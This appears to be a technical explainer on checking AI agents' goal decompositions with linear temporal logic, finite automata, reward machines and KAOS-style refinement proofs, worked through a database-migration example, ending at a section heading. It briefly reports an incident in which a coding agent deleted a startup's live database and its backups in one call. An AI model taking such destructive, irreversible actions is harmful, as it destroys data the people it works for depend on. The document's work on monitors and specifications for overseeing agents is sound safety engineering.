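# Using temporal logic and reward machines to check how language models break goals into subgoals

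## Goals, subgoals and the formal languages used to state them

A language model that works as an agent, running commands and calling tools as well as writing text, often breaks a goal into subgoals. The set of subgoals it proposes, usually in some order, is called a goal decomposition. A supervisor can check the agent's progress against the subgoals, but an agent can meet every subgoal and still miss the goal. Formal languages for stating which sequences of events are acceptable existed before language models. Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for verifying programs; its formulas describe how facts may change over time. Finite automata track such a description step by step. Reward machines, which come from reinforcement learning (the training of agents by numerical reward), are automata that attach a reward to each transition between states.

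### A database migration

Suppose an engineer asks a model to migrate a customer's database to a new server. The model proposes four subgoals: back up the database, verify the backup, delete the old copy, notify the customer. (Loading the data onto the new server would add one more subgoal and one more letter, and the example leaves it out.)

A formal statement about this job needs a vocabulary of atomic propositions, which are basic yes-or-no statements about one step. Six are enough.

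| Letter | Kind | True at a step when |
|---|---|---|
| b | event | the agent makes the backup |
| v | event | the agent verifies the backup |
| d | event | the agent runs a delete command on the old copy |
| n | event | the agent notifies the customer |
| o | state | the old copy is intact after the step |
| k | state | the backup is intact after the step |

An event is true only at the step where it happens, while a state stays true for as long as the condition lasts. d and o have to be separate because a delete command can fail, and because the old copy can disappear without anyone running a command.

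A trace is the sequence of steps of one run, each step written as the set of propositions true at it. If the migration goes to plan, the trace is

{b, o, k}, {v, o, k}, {d, k}, {n, k}

and any letter missing from a set is false at that step.

A labelling function, written L: S × A × S → 2^P in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), decides which letters go into each set. It takes the situation before an action, the action, and the situation after, and returns the subset of the propositions P that are true. For the migration, L might be a script that reads the command log and the state of the storage, or a second model that reads the transcript. The choice of L affects what a formula checks. One version might set v to true whenever the verification command exits without an error, and another only when a test restore matches the original row for row, yet every formula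 containing v would be written the same way under both. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that nearly all reinforcement learning methods built on formal languages use a labelling function that somebody wrote by hand for a simulator. Their own system trains a classifier to do the labelling, using example runs that are already labelled.

### The temporal operators

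LTL combines atomic propositions with the logical connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") and with temporal operators, which refer to the current or later steps of a trace. The main temporal operators are X ("next"), F ("eventually"), G ("always"), U ("until") and W ("weak until"). A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at the trace's first step. The short traces below leave out letters that don't affect whether the formula is true.

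| Formula | True at a step when | A trace that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| X v | there is a next step and v is true at it | {b}, {v} |
| F n | n is true now or at some later step | {b}, {v}, {n} |
| G o | o is true now and at every later step | {b, o}, {v, o} |
| ¬d U v | v is true now or later, and d is false at every step before that | {b}, {v}, {d} |
| ¬d W v | ¬d U v is true, or d is false from now on | {b}, {b} |

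The last two rows differ only on runs in which verification never happens. The trace {b}, {b}, where the agent makes two backups and stops, satisfies ¬d W v but not ¬d U v. In general, φ W ψ is shorthand for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

The form ¬d W v is common in practice. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, list it among the standard patterns for describing business processes. They call it "precedence", meaning that one task may run only if another has run before it. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of formula templates, uses the same form for "S precedes P".

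However, the formula allows a step {v, d}, because the definition of U constrains d only at steps strictly before the one where v is true. If the agent runs a single script that both verifies and deletes, and the labelling function records the script as one step, the formula cannot distinguish a script that verifies first from one that deletes first. The stricter ¬d W (v ∧ ¬d) rules out this case because it requires a step with verification and no deletion before any deletion.

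### The intent as a formula

The intent is what the engineer wants, including conditions that nobody wrote into the request. For the migration it comes to

(¬d W v) ∧ F d ∧ F n ∧ G(o ∨ k)

In words, the agent does not run a delete command on the old copy before it has verified the backup. At some point it runs such a command, and at some point it notifies the customer. After every step, at least one of the old copy and the backup is intact.

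People often leave conditions like this last one unstated. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the startup PocketOS's live database and its backups with one call, because both were on the same storage volume, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026). That single step made both o and k false.

The formula deliberately leaves the order of d and n open, so an agent may warn the customer before deleting or report afterwards. It also omits b, because the engineer cares about having a good backup, not about the act of making one. It doesn't need F v, because every run that satisfies the formula already includes a verification. Specification Patterns gives an equivalent form of weak until under which ¬d W v becomes F d → (¬d U v), which means that if a delete ever happens, none happens until verification. The formula's second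 conjunct, F d, makes the "if" part true, so ¬d U v holds, and this implies F v.

### Prohibitions and achievements

The four conjuncts are of two kinds, and the difference determines when a violation can be detected. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, describe a safety property as stipulating that some "bad thing" does not happen. Their formal definition adds that a violation occurs at an identifiable point and cannot be remedied afterwards. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, define a bad prefix as a finite initial part of a run after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A safety property is then one for which every violating run has a bad prefix.

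Both ¬d W v and G(o ∨ k) are safety properties. The stretch {b, o, k}, {d, k} is a bad prefix for ¬d W v, and verifying one step later does not change that. For G(o ∨ k), any stretch that reaches a step with neither o nor k is a bad prefix. The trace still fails the formula if the engineer then finds a third copy on a laptop and restores everything within the minute, even if the customer is satisfied.

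F d and F n require the agent to get something done. Alpern and Schneider call such requirements liveness properties, meaning that every finite stretch has some continuation that satisfies the property. A monitor watching an endless run can therefore confirm F n when the notification goes out but can never refute it, because the notification might still come. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as their example of a property that is neither safety nor liveness, and split it into a prohibition, which is a safety property ("no delete before verification"), and a liveness property ("verification eventually happens"). They also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Writing the intent with W keeps the prohibition in its own conjunct, so a monitor can watch it separately.

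### Finite and infinite traces

Pnueli's LTL is defined over infinite traces, which suits an operating system or a server that should never stop, but a migration ends. De Giacomo and Vardi set out a version for finite traces, LTLf, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013). It has the same syntax as LTL, and its operators are defined as in the table above, except that "later" now means "later, up to the last step". *DeepDFA* (2026) describes LTLf as adequate for planning problems with a limited horizon, especially for expressing goals and safety constraints. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of formal methods for agents built on language models, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues define an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions, so they evaluate the resulting trace under LTLf.

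Using finite traces changes how some formulas behave. At the last step, X φ is false even when φ is trivially true, so ¬X true holds only at the last step. LTLf therefore has a second "next" operator, the weak next N φ, which is true if φ holds at the next step or if there is no next step. F n also becomes refutable, because a run that ends without a notification violates it. For this reason, De Giacomo and Vardi remark that "liveness" is not a fully appropriate name on finite traces.

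Nesting "always" and "eventually" is also much less useful on finite traces. On an infinite trace, GF k means that the backup is intact infinitely often, and FG k means that it stays intact from some step on. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace both mean that k is true at the last step.

Some formulas even change from possible to impossible. De Giacomo and colleagues give one that, put in the letters of the migration, requires at least one backup, a verification after each backup, a backup after each verification, and never both in one step:

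F b ∧ G(b → F v) ∧ G(v → F b) ∧ G(¬b ∨ ¬v)

A run that alternates b and v forever satisfies it. No finite run does, because whichever of the two events comes last is never followed by the other. An engineer who writes a rule for a nightly backup service and then applies it to a single job could end up with a specification that no run can meet.

Where the trace ends also affects whether the formula matches the intent, because on a finite trace G(o ∨ k) requires nothing after the last step. If the log closes when the notification goes out, the run counts as a success even if a clean-up job removes the backup a minute later. A person has to choose where the trace ends, and the formula does not record that choice.

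### From a formula to an automaton

Every LTLf formula has a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) writes the automaton as a tuple (2^AP, Q, q₀, δ, F). 2^AP is the input alphabet, in which each letter is a set of atomic propositions. Q is a finite set of states, q₀ is the initial state, and δ is the function that gives the next state from the current state and the current set of propositions. F is the set of accepting states, not the operator "eventually". The automaton accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state after the last step.

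For ¬d W v three states suffice. Call them waiting, released and broken, with waiting as the initial state.

- In waiting, a step with v leads to released. A step with d and without v leads to broken. A step with neither leaves the automaton in waiting.
- In released and in broken, every step leaves the automaton where it is.

The accepting states are waiting and released. On the planned trace, the automaton stays in waiting after reading {b, o, k}, moves to released on {v, o, k}, and stays there through {d, k} and {n, k}, so it accepts. On the trace {b, o, k}, {d, k}, {v, k}, it stays in waiting, moves to broken, and remains there because the verification comes too late, so it rejects. No accepting state is reachable from broken, so any prefix that leads there is a bad prefix.

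Automata can be much larger than the formulas they come from. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a two-stage construction that translates the formula into a nondeterministic automaton and then converts that into a deterministic one. Each stage can increase the size exponentially. The automaton for the whole intent still needs only seven states: one for "broken", and six that combine how far the job has got (backup not verified, backup verified but old copy not deleted, or old copy deleted) with whether the customer has heard.

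The same authors use such formulas to steer a process while it runs, and their terms fit the migration. A task is legal at a given point if the run can still be continued after that task in a way that satisfies all the constraints. A constraint is pending if the trace so far does not satisfy it, and the run may end when no constraint is pending. After the single step {b, o, k}, deleting is not legal, and F d and F n are pending, so the agent may not stop. Deleting becomes legal after {v, o, k}.

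### Reward machines

An automaton gives a verdict on a run, whereas reinforcement learning needs numbers. Toro Icarte and colleagues devised the reward machine to supply them. It is a finite-state machine that takes the same sets of propositions as input and outputs reward as it moves. For a set of propositions P, a set S of environment states and a set A of actions, they define it as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩, in which U and F are again sets and not operators:

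- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one it starts in.
- F is a set of terminal states, separate from U, in which the machine stops.
- δᵤ: U × 2^P → U ∪ F gives the next machine state from the current one and the set of true propositions.
- δᵣ assigns to each machine state a reward function on S × A × S, so that the agent earns reward by different rules at different stages.

In a simple reward machine, δᵣ takes the machine state and the set of true propositions and returns a number. This version is enough for the migration, and it is easy to draw, with circles for states and arrows each labelled with a pair ⟨condition, reward⟩.

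The machine for the model's four subgoals has five states in a row. An arrow labelled ⟨b, 0⟩ runs from u₀ to u₁, ⟨v, 0⟩ from u₁ to u₂, ⟨d, 0⟩ from u₂ to u₃, and ⟨n, 1⟩ from u₃ to the terminal state t. Whenever the condition on the outgoing arrow is false, the machine stays in its current state and outputs 0. The planned trace moves the machine one state to the right at each step and produces a reward of 1 at the end.

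The reward here also depends on the state of the machine. The same notification earns 1 if the machine is in u₃ and nothing if it is in u₁. Most learning algorithms assume that reward depends only on the current situation and the action, so Toro Icarte and colleagues give the agent the pair (s, u), the state of the environment together with the state of the machine. The machine state records how far the task has progressed. The reward then depends only on the current pair and the action, and standard algorithms apply unchanged.

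There is more than one sensible way to assign rewards. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), who use a variant of the definition with a single accepting state, mention three: a reward of 1 only on completion, a reward of 1 for each move to a new state, and rewards shaped by the remaining distance to the accepting state. An agent that backs up, verifies and deletes but never tells the customer earns nothing if only completion is rewarded, and three quarters of the maximum if each move to a new state is rewarded.

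The four-stage machine encodes the model's subgoals in order, but it does not match the intent exactly. It can be too strict because it makes only one move per step. A backup tool that copies and verifies in one command produces the step {b, v, o, k}, which advances the machine only from u₀ to u₁. The machine then needs another v to advance. If the agent goes on to delete and notify without one, the run satisfies the intent but receives no reward. The machine can also be too lenient, because an early delete does not change its state and none of its arrows depend on o or k.

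The standard way to fix this leniency is to add a terminal state that gives no reward. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' example, an agent in a grid of offices must deliver coffee without stepping on the decorations, and breaking one sends the machine to such a state. The migration machine can also have arrows to a terminal state, from u₀ and u₁ for a delete without verification and from every state for ¬o ∧ ¬k. The conditions on the arrows leaving a state must then be mutually exclusive, or the next state is ambiguous, so the arrow from u₂ to u₃ must be labelled d ∧ (o ∨ k) instead of d.

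### Where a specification can act

A specification is a formula or automaton that defines which courses of events are acceptable. It can be used to check the migration at three stages, which Dantas and colleagues distinguish as before execution, during a run, and afterwards on the run's record. Before the agent acts, a checker can test whether every trace that meets the proposed subgoals also satisfies the intent.

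A program can enforce ¬d W v while the agent runs. It runs the formula's three-state automaton, intercepts commands from the agent to the database, and blocks any delete command while the automaton is in the waiting state. The program needs only a labelling function that reports v and d correctly, and that reports d before the delete command takes effect. It does not need access to the agent's reasoning.

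A specification can also shape the training reward through a reward machine, which an engineer writes by hand, derives automatically from a formula, or asks a language model to write. The specification then changes which behaviour earns reward while the agent learns, but it doesn't block any actions, so an agent trained on the repaired reward machine can still delete the old copy first on a later job.

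## Testing whether the subgoals add up to the goal

Checking a decomposition before the agent acts means determining whether every trace that meets the subgoals also satisfies the goal. Requirements engineers, who establish what a system must do before anyone builds it, have worked on this question since the 1990s. Much of their work is part of KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied"), a method in which an analyst splits a broad goal into subgoals until they can assign each one to a single person, device or program.

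### When a refinement is correct

KAOS separates what people want from how the world behaves. That train doors stay closed while the train moves is a goal. That a train moves exactly when its speed is not zero is a domain property, which holds whatever anyone wants. Axel van Lamsweerde, in *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, writes Dom for the set of domain properties. Subgoals σ₁, …, σₙ then correctly refine a goal φ under three conditions:

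- Completeness: Dom and the subgoals together entail φ, so every trace that satisfies all of them also satisfies φ.
- Consistency: at least one trace satisfies Dom and all the subgoals.
- Minimality: dropping any one subgoal breaks the entailment.

Letier and van Lamsweerde's *Deriving Operational Software Specifications from System Goals* gives a small example in which the goal is for a mine's pump to run whenever the water is too high. The three subgoals are that the sensor's flag goes up when the water is too high, that the controller turns the switch on when the flag is up, and that the pump runs when the switch is on. Without the first subgoal, the other two would still be met if the flag never went up and the mine flooded.

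The subgoals must be consistent because contradictory formulas entail every formula. The rule for a nightly backup service, for example, requires at least one backup, a later verification for every backup, and a later backup for every verification. No finite run can satisfy this rule, so an agent that proposed it as its subgoals would pass the completeness test for any goal.

Minimality matters less for safety. A redundant subgoal wastes effort, but every run that meets the full set of subgoals still satisfies the goal. Redundancy can still be a useful warning, because the extra subgoal may serve a purpose outside the written goal.

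Some premises describe what people or devices outside the software are supposed to do. Van Lamsweerde calls these expectations, and gives the example of passengers leaving the train when its doors open at their destination. The software cannot enforce an expectation, so an argument that relies on one holds only if those people or devices behave as expected. The term "domain assumption" covers both domain properties and expectations.

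### Milestones

An analyst need not prove every refinement from scratch. Darimont and van Lamsweerde (1996), in *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration*, developed refinement patterns, which are templates that a prover verifies once and an analyst then fills in. One of the most frequent introduces a milestone, an intermediate condition on the way to a target. For a starting condition C, a milestone M and a target T, it splits the goal

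G(C → F T)

into the subgoals

G(C → F M) and G(M → F T).

The proof is that if C is true at some step, M is true at that step or a later one, and T is true at the same step as M or a later one.

Milestone refinement ensures that the agent reaches the target after the milestone, but it doesn't stop the agent from also reaching the target earlier. If C is the backup, M is verification and T is deletion, the trace {b}, {d}, {v}, {d} meets both subgoals and the goal, even though the first deletion comes before the verification. An engineer who wants to forbid that early deletion has to add the prohibition as a separate subgoal.

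A related version treats goals as events. Each event has a guard, which is the condition under which it may occur, and a postcondition, which is true afterwards. As Tueno Fotso, Frappier and colleagues (2018) set out in *SysML/KAOS Domain Models and B System Specifications*, a prover must then establish three things about a first stage and a second stage. The first stage's guard must imply the parent's guard, and the second stage's postcondition must imply the parent's postcondition. Finally,

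G(post₁ → F guard₂)

must hold, which means that completing the first stage always leads to a state in which the second may start. If verification is the first stage and deletion the second, a write lock on the old server that nobody ever lifts would violate this condition. Even when the condition holds, the second stage may never take place, because a guard only permits an event.

Another pattern shows how easily a person leaves out a subgoal. Van Lamsweerde's example is a train that should move to the next block of track. The proposed subgoals are that the signal eventually turns to "go", and that a train on its block with the signal at "go" eventually reaches the next block. The matching pattern has a third part, G(C → (C W T)), which here means that the train stays on its current block until it reaches the next one. Without this part, the train could roll back to the previous block before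 the signal changes, and the second subgoal would never apply to it.

### Searching for a counterexample

Patterns help only where a refinement matches one. For LTLf there is a general test:

1. Form the conjunction Dom ∧ σ₁ ∧ … ∧ σₙ ∧ ¬φ.
2. Build a finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it.
3. Search for a path from the initial state to an accepting state.

If the search finds a path, the sets of propositions along it form a trace that meets every subgoal but fails the goal. An engineer can read this counterexample to see how the job would go wrong. If there is no path, the subgoals entail the goal for traces of every length, because the automaton has finitely many states and the search has covered all the reachable ones.

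The same search can also test consistency and minimality. To test consistency, the engineer removes ¬φ from the conjunction and looks for a trace, which would show that the subgoals can all be satisfied together. For minimality, the engineer keeps ¬φ and repeats the search with a different subgoal left out each time. The decomposition is minimal if every one of these searches finds a counterexample. A decomposition with n subgoals therefore needs n + 2 searches.

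De Giacomo and Vardi show that deciding entailment in LTLf is PSPACE-complete. The memory required grows only polynomially with the length of the formulas, because an algorithm can construct the automaton's states as it reaches them instead of storing them all. Every known algorithm still takes exponential time in the worst case. De Giacomo and Vardi prove the hardness result by using LTLf to encode STRIPS planning, a classic form of planning in which each action has preconditions and effects. In the worst case, checking a decomposition is therefore as hard as finding a plan from scratch, though a model's list of four or five subgoals is usually far from that case.

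Van Lamsweerde describes a more limited tool called FAUST, which passes the same conjunction to a satisfiability solver. The user first picks particular objects, such as two trains and three blocks, and a maximum trace length. A search within these bounds can find errors in a refinement but cannot prove that there are none. The automaton removes the bound on length but not the bound on objects, because LTLf's propositions concern fixed objects. A batch of forty databases would need forty sets of propositions.

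### Ordering the migration's subgoals

The intent for the migration has four conjuncts. Leaving G(o ∨ k) aside for the moment, the other three are

(¬d W v) ∧ F d ∧ F n

The most literal version of the model's subgoals is

F b ∧ F v ∧ F d ∧ F n

F d and F n appear in both formulas, so a trace that meets the subgoals can fail the goal only by violating ¬d W v. An automaton for the test can record which of the four events have happened, along with the state of the three-state automaton for ¬d W v (waiting, released or broken). Twenty combinations can occur, and the only accepting one is that in which all four events have happened and ¬d W v is broken.

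The trace {b}, {d}, {v}, {n} leads there because all four events happen and the delete breaks the prohibition. The agent deletes the original before verifying the backup. If the backup had been corrupt, the agent would have had no original left to copy again.

An obvious repair is to nest the subgoals so that they come in order:

F(b ∧ F(v ∧ F(d ∧ F n)))

This requires a backup at some step, a verification at that step or later, a delete at that step or later, and then a notification in the same way. It excludes the first counterexample, in which no delete follows the verification. But it still admits

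{d}, {b}, {v}, {d}, {n}

because the second delete satisfies the formula and nothing in the formula restricts the first. Such a run could easily happen. The delete command times out halfway, the agent backs up what is left, verifies that backup against what is left, deletes the rest and reports success. The four-stage reward machine without the added terminal state pays its full reward for this trace. Nested "eventually" operators put one occurrence of each event in order, whereas a prohibition has to apply to every occurrence.

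Adding ¬d W v to the subgoals rules out both traces. The first trace violates it at its second step, and the second trace at its first. Both the nested and unnested versions then entail the three conjuncts.

The unnested version now fails the minimality test, because F b and F v are redundant. F v follows from ¬d W v and F d, and F b is not needed because no conjunct of the intent mentions b. The agent still has to make a backup, since it cannot verify one that does not exist. If the engineer adds this as the domain assumption ¬v W b, then F b also follows from the other formulas. A list of subgoals can be useful to an agent as instructions even if some of them add nothing to the proof.

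### Proving that a copy always survives

The conjunct G(o ∨ k) needs more work, because o and k describe the state of the storage while the subgoals mention only events. A search finds the counterexample {b, o, k}, {v, o, k}, {d}, {n}, in which the backup disappears along with the old copy. Nothing in the subgoals excludes this, so the engineer has to state how the storage behaves. Two domain assumptions are enough:

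- o W d: the old copy is intact at every step before the first delete command, or throughout if there is none.
- G(v → G k): from the step at which the agent verifies the backup, the backup stays intact.

Together with ¬d W v, they entail G(o ∨ k). To prove this, take any trace that satisfies all three formulas and any step i of that trace.

Suppose first that no delete command has run at step i or earlier. Then either the first delete comes after step i or the trace contains no delete. In both cases, o W d requires o to be true at step i.

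Now suppose a delete command ran at some step j ≤ i. Since d happens, ¬d W v can be true only if v is true at some step m with no delete before m. The delete at j means that m ≤ j, and so m ≤ i. By G(v → G k), k is true at every step from m onward, including i.

Either way, o ∨ k is true at step i. Since i could be any step, G(o ∨ k) holds.

The proof uses o W d only for steps before the first delete. From the first delete onwards, it uses the prohibition ¬d W v and the assumption G(v → G k). The prohibition ensures that a verification happens no later than the delete, and the assumption guarantees the backup from that verification onwards. The proof does not use F b, F v, F d or F n, which makes sense because an agent that does nothing also leaves the data safe.

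None of the three premises is dispensable. Dropping one of them admits a short trace that fails G(o ∨ k):

| Dropped premise | Trace that satisfies the other two | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| ¬d W v | {d} | The agent deletes the only copy |
| o W d | { } | The old copy is missing although nobody has run a delete command |
| G(v → G k) | {v, o, k}, {d} | The backup disappears after the agent has verified it |

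The premises are also consistent, since the planned trace {b, o, k}, {v, o, k}, {d, k}, {n, k} satisfies all of them.

The engineer still has to check whether the two assumptions are true. The assumption o W d resembles a frame axiom, a statement that something stays as it is unless a named action changes it. De Giacomo and Vardi use frame axioms in their encoding of planning. In the migration, this assumption would be false if another team's clean-up job could remove the old copy. The assumption G(v → G k) is closer to an expectation, because somebody has to keep the backup safe. It is false if one command can wipe the volume that holds both copies.

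### Decompositions written by language models

A language model can write a KAOS-style goal graph that no one checks with the entailment test. In *Language models are robotic planners*, Sharfuddin and Breaux (2024) had GPT-4 and two other OpenAI models plan household tasks for a virtual person in the simulator VirtualHome. The prompt was C++ code that defined classes for goals and refinements, listed the available actions, gave one worked example, and broke off at the start of a new goal, such as having the floor lamp in the home office turned on. The model completed the code with a list of subgoals. Both the worked example and the sample response printed in the paper carry the label COMPLETE_REFINEMENT, which means that no subgoal is missing, but no program checked whether the label was correct.

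Instead, they compared each plan with plans that people had written. The score was the length of the longest sequence of steps that appears in the same order in both plans, divided by the length of the longer plan. On 20 tasks, GPT-4 scored 94.17% overall and exactly matched a human plan on 14 of them.

This similarity measure can give very different results from an entailment test. GPT-4's plan for raising the blinds left out both steps in which the person pulls them, yet it scored 0.61. Its plan for turning off the bedroom light scored 0.83, losing points for a harmless extra step in which the person finds the light. The tasks also involved only goals to achieve, with nothing to maintain or avoid. The migration's subgoals failed because a prohibition was missing, so these tasks would not test for that kind of failure.

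The same researchers, Sharfuddin and Breaux, later had GPT-4o extract goals from transcripts of requirements interviews and arrange them in a refinement graph (*Generative Goal Modeling*, 2025). Human annotators judged 72.2% of the refinement links accurate. The method relies on textual entailment, meaning it uses a language model to judge whether one statement follows from another, without producing a proof or a counterexample.

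*Event-B Agent* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) makes provers part of its workflow. Event-B is a language for modelling a system as a set of events that change variables, with invariants that must remain true after every event. An engineer starts from an abstract model and adds detail in stages. At each stage the tools generate proof obligations, which are statements that a prover must establish before the stage counts as correct. For instance, the prover must show that a detailed event can occur only when the abstract event it refines could also have occurred, and that its effects match those of the abstract event.

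In Wang and colleagues' system, GPT-5 reads requirements in English and distributes them over a series of models, from abstract to detailed. It also proposes gluing invariants, which relate the variables of one model to those of the next. It then writes the formal model for each stage. A model checker looks for violations up to a bound, and automatic provers attempt the proof obligations. When a proof fails, GPT-5 selects a repair from a fixed library, such as strengthening an invariant or an event's guard. The system accepts a repair only if a prover then proves the obligation, and it reruns the earlier proofs after every change to the model.

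Wang and colleagues give the example of a search for the smallest value in a list. The abstract model requires only that the search end at the position of the minimum. The detailed model adds an index that scans the list. The gluing invariant, which connects the steps of the scan to the goal, states that the current candidate is the smallest value scanned so far. Wang and colleagues compare the result with that of PAT-Agent, an earlier system that relies on model checking alone. PAT-Agent's model passed its check but was correct only for lists whose minimum is 3.

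Wang and colleagues tested their tool on 27 systems with an average of 182 proof obligations each. The tool discharged 97.86% of the obligations. It also fulfilled 93.79% of the requirements, where a requirement counts as fulfilled if it appears in the model and the provers discharge every obligation attached to it. PAT-Agent, the best of the three alternatives they tried, fulfilled 75.78%. A run took an average of 74 minutes and about 1.7 million tokens.

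| Test systems | Requirements in each | Requirements fulfilled | Refinement obligations discharged | Refinement obligations discharged without repair guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3–8 | 94.17% | 100% | 77.78% |
| Medium | 9–13 | 93.47% | 95.56% | 78.78% |
| Complex | 14–24 | 93.73% | 82.13% | 46.53% |

Proving the refinement obligations comes closest to the entailment test, because it shows that a detailed model preserves what the abstract one guaranteed. Almost a fifth of these obligations remained unproved for the complex systems. An unproved obligation may still be true, because automatic provers often fail on true statements. But Wang and colleagues assume that a requirement fulfilled in an early model stays fulfilled in all later ones, which is certain only if every refinement obligation holds. The 93.73% share of fulfilled requirements for complex systems is therefore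 less reliable than the share for simple systems.

The proofs are limited in two further ways. First, GPT-5 itself labels which part of the model represents which requirement, so a prover can confirm a formula that is weaker than the English sentence it is supposed to express. Second, a stronger guard can preserve an invariant by preventing an event from ever occurring. For example, a migration model whose delete event could never occur would satisfy G(o ∨ k), but the old copy would stay on the server forever.

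### Where the parent goal comes from

All of these tests compare subgoals with a formal goal that somebody has to write. One could object that this only moves the problem, because an engineer who forgets to tell the agent that one copy must always survive will probably also forget to write G(o ∨ k). In *Towards Deriving Verification Properties*, Winikoff (2019) notes that formal methods generally take the property to verify as given, and doubts that anyone can usefully formalise an aim like "do no harm" directly.

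Winikoff proposes a procedure for turning such an aim into formulas. The analyst lists the ways the aim could fail in the particular system, refines each one until it is specific enough to write in LTL, and negates the resulting formulas to get the properties to verify. For the migration, the aim might be that the customer loses no data. The customer loses data if at some step neither copy is intact, which is F(¬o ∧ ¬k), and negating this gives G(o ∨ k).

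After each refinement the analyst also asks whether the list is complete. In Winikoff's example of a robot that looks after an elderly person, the analyst lists too little food, too little drink and wrong medication as ways of failing to keep the person healthy. Avoiding all three would not guarantee good health, since people also need exercise and company. The analyst can find a gap in the migration's intent by asking the same question. If the customer keeps writing to the old database after the agent has made the backup, the backup can stay intact and still lack the latest orders.

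The objection still holds for conditions that nobody thinks of, because the procedure depends on the analyst's knowledge. However, a formal goal can be useful without being complete. An engineer who writes only G(o ∨ k) can test any decomposition against it, and a counterexample that is possible in practice reveals a real defect, whatever else the goal should have contained. Goals also tend to outlast the plans for reaching them. Letier and van Lamsweerde expect higher-level goals to be more stable, and a team that has written G(o ∨ k) once can reuse it for every migration plan a model proposes. It helps if different authors write the goal and the subgoals, because a model that writes both may omit the same condition from both, and the test would then pass.

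The proof also gives the engineer specific assumptions to investigate. The model's four subgoals do not mention who else can delete the old copy or how long the backup lasts, but the proof of G(o ∨ k) requires an assumption about each, o W d and G(v → G k). It is easy to make such assumptions too strong. Winikoff's robot example includes the rule that reminding a person to do something ensures that they do it. Winikoff concedes that this rule is too strong, since a reminder only makes the action more likely.

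## What temporal logic and reward machines cannot express

The entailment test works only if the goal can be expressed as a formula. LTLf can express all four conjuncts of the migration's intent, but people also set tasks that LTL cannot express, that finite automata cannot express, or that reward machines cannot express.

### Every second step

An engineer might want an agent to check the server's health at every odd-numbered step, while leaving it free to run extra checks in between. A finite automaton needs three states for this rule. In "due", a step with a check leads to "free" and a step without one leads to "broken". In "free", every step leads back to "due".

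Pierre Wolper proved in 1983 that no LTL formula can express the rule that c must be true at every odd-numbered step. For example, c ∧ G(c → X X c) is too strict, because one optional check at step 2 would make checks at steps 4, 6 and 8 compulsory. Wolper's proof uses endless traces in which c is true for i steps, false for one step, and true forever after. A formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on all such traces with i greater than n. The missing check falls at step i + 1, so the rule holds exactly when i is odd. Any formula therefore gives the wrong result for either i = n + 1 or i = n + 2.

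*LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) notes that LTL can express the properties that first-order logic can define over infinite sequences. Automata on infinite traces can express more. They match monadic second-order logic, which can also quantify over sets of steps, such as the set of odd steps. An engineer can easily work around this gap by having the labelling function make an extra letter e true at odd steps. The formula G(e → c) then requires c at every odd step.

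### One approval for each deletion

The agent might instead work through a queue of databases whose length nobody knows in advance, with each approval from a person permitting one deletion. No finite automaton can check that deletions never outnumber approvals.

Suppose an automaton with m states could check that an agent never deletes more databases than it has approvals for. There are m + 1 possible approval counts from 0 to m, so two of them, i and j with i < j, must leave the automaton in the same state. If the agent then deletes j databases, the automaton passes through the same states in both cases and gives the same verdict, even though the deletions are acceptable after j approvals and a violation after i.

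The argument also applies to LTLf, because every LTLf formula can be translated into a finite automaton, and to reward machines, because they have finitely many states. It no longer holds if the number of unused approvals is limited. If at most 40 are ever unused at one time, 41 states to count them (0 to 40) and one "broken" state are enough.

### Secrets

Suppose the database records which customers are behind on their payments, and the agent's public status page must not reveal who they are. Here s means "this customer is behind" and w means "the page shows a warning". Agent A always posts a warning and agent B never does, so neither reveals who is behind. Agent C leaks the secret because it posts a warning exactly when the customer is behind.

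| Agent | Run with a customer who is behind | Run with a customer who is not |
|---|---|---|
| A | {s, w} | {w} |
| B | {s} | { } |
| C | {s, w} | { } |

Every run of C is also a run of A or B. A formula that is true on every run of A and every run of B is therefore true on every run of C, so no formula about single runs can accept both A and B but reject C.

Reward machines fail on the same example. An agent D that posts a warning only when the customer is not behind leaks just as much as C. Together, A and B produce the same four runs as C and D, so the expected rewards of A and B have the same sum as those of C and D. No reward machine can therefore rank both discreet agents above both leaky ones.

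Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a property of a whole set of traces. HyperLTL extends LTL with quantifiers over traces, which lets it state such properties. The formula ∀π ∀π′ G(w_π ↔ w_π′) requires any two traces to show warnings at the same steps.

### Names and amounts

The rule ¬d W v does not record which database the agent verified or deleted. Using separate letters for each database solves this only if the engineer knows all the names in advance, because no finite list of letters is enough when names first appear during the run. Amounts raise the same problem, as in a rule that a refund may not exceed the original payment.

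The labelling function can take over the work. It could keep a list of verified names and make a letter u true whenever the agent deletes a database that is not on the list. The formula is then just G ¬u. But the actual rule now sits in the labelling function's code, which the entailment test does not examine. (A constraint solver for argument values is another option while the agent runs.)

### Degrees of success

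A formula is either true or false on a trace. An engineer who would accept an hour of downtime but prefers a minute can write a formula for either limit, but neither formula expresses the preference. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that must bring mail and coffee to an office. Either order is acceptable, but the robot should preferably get the mail first so that the coffee stays hot. A reward machine can give a higher reward for the preferred order.

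### Comparing objectives by how they rank policies

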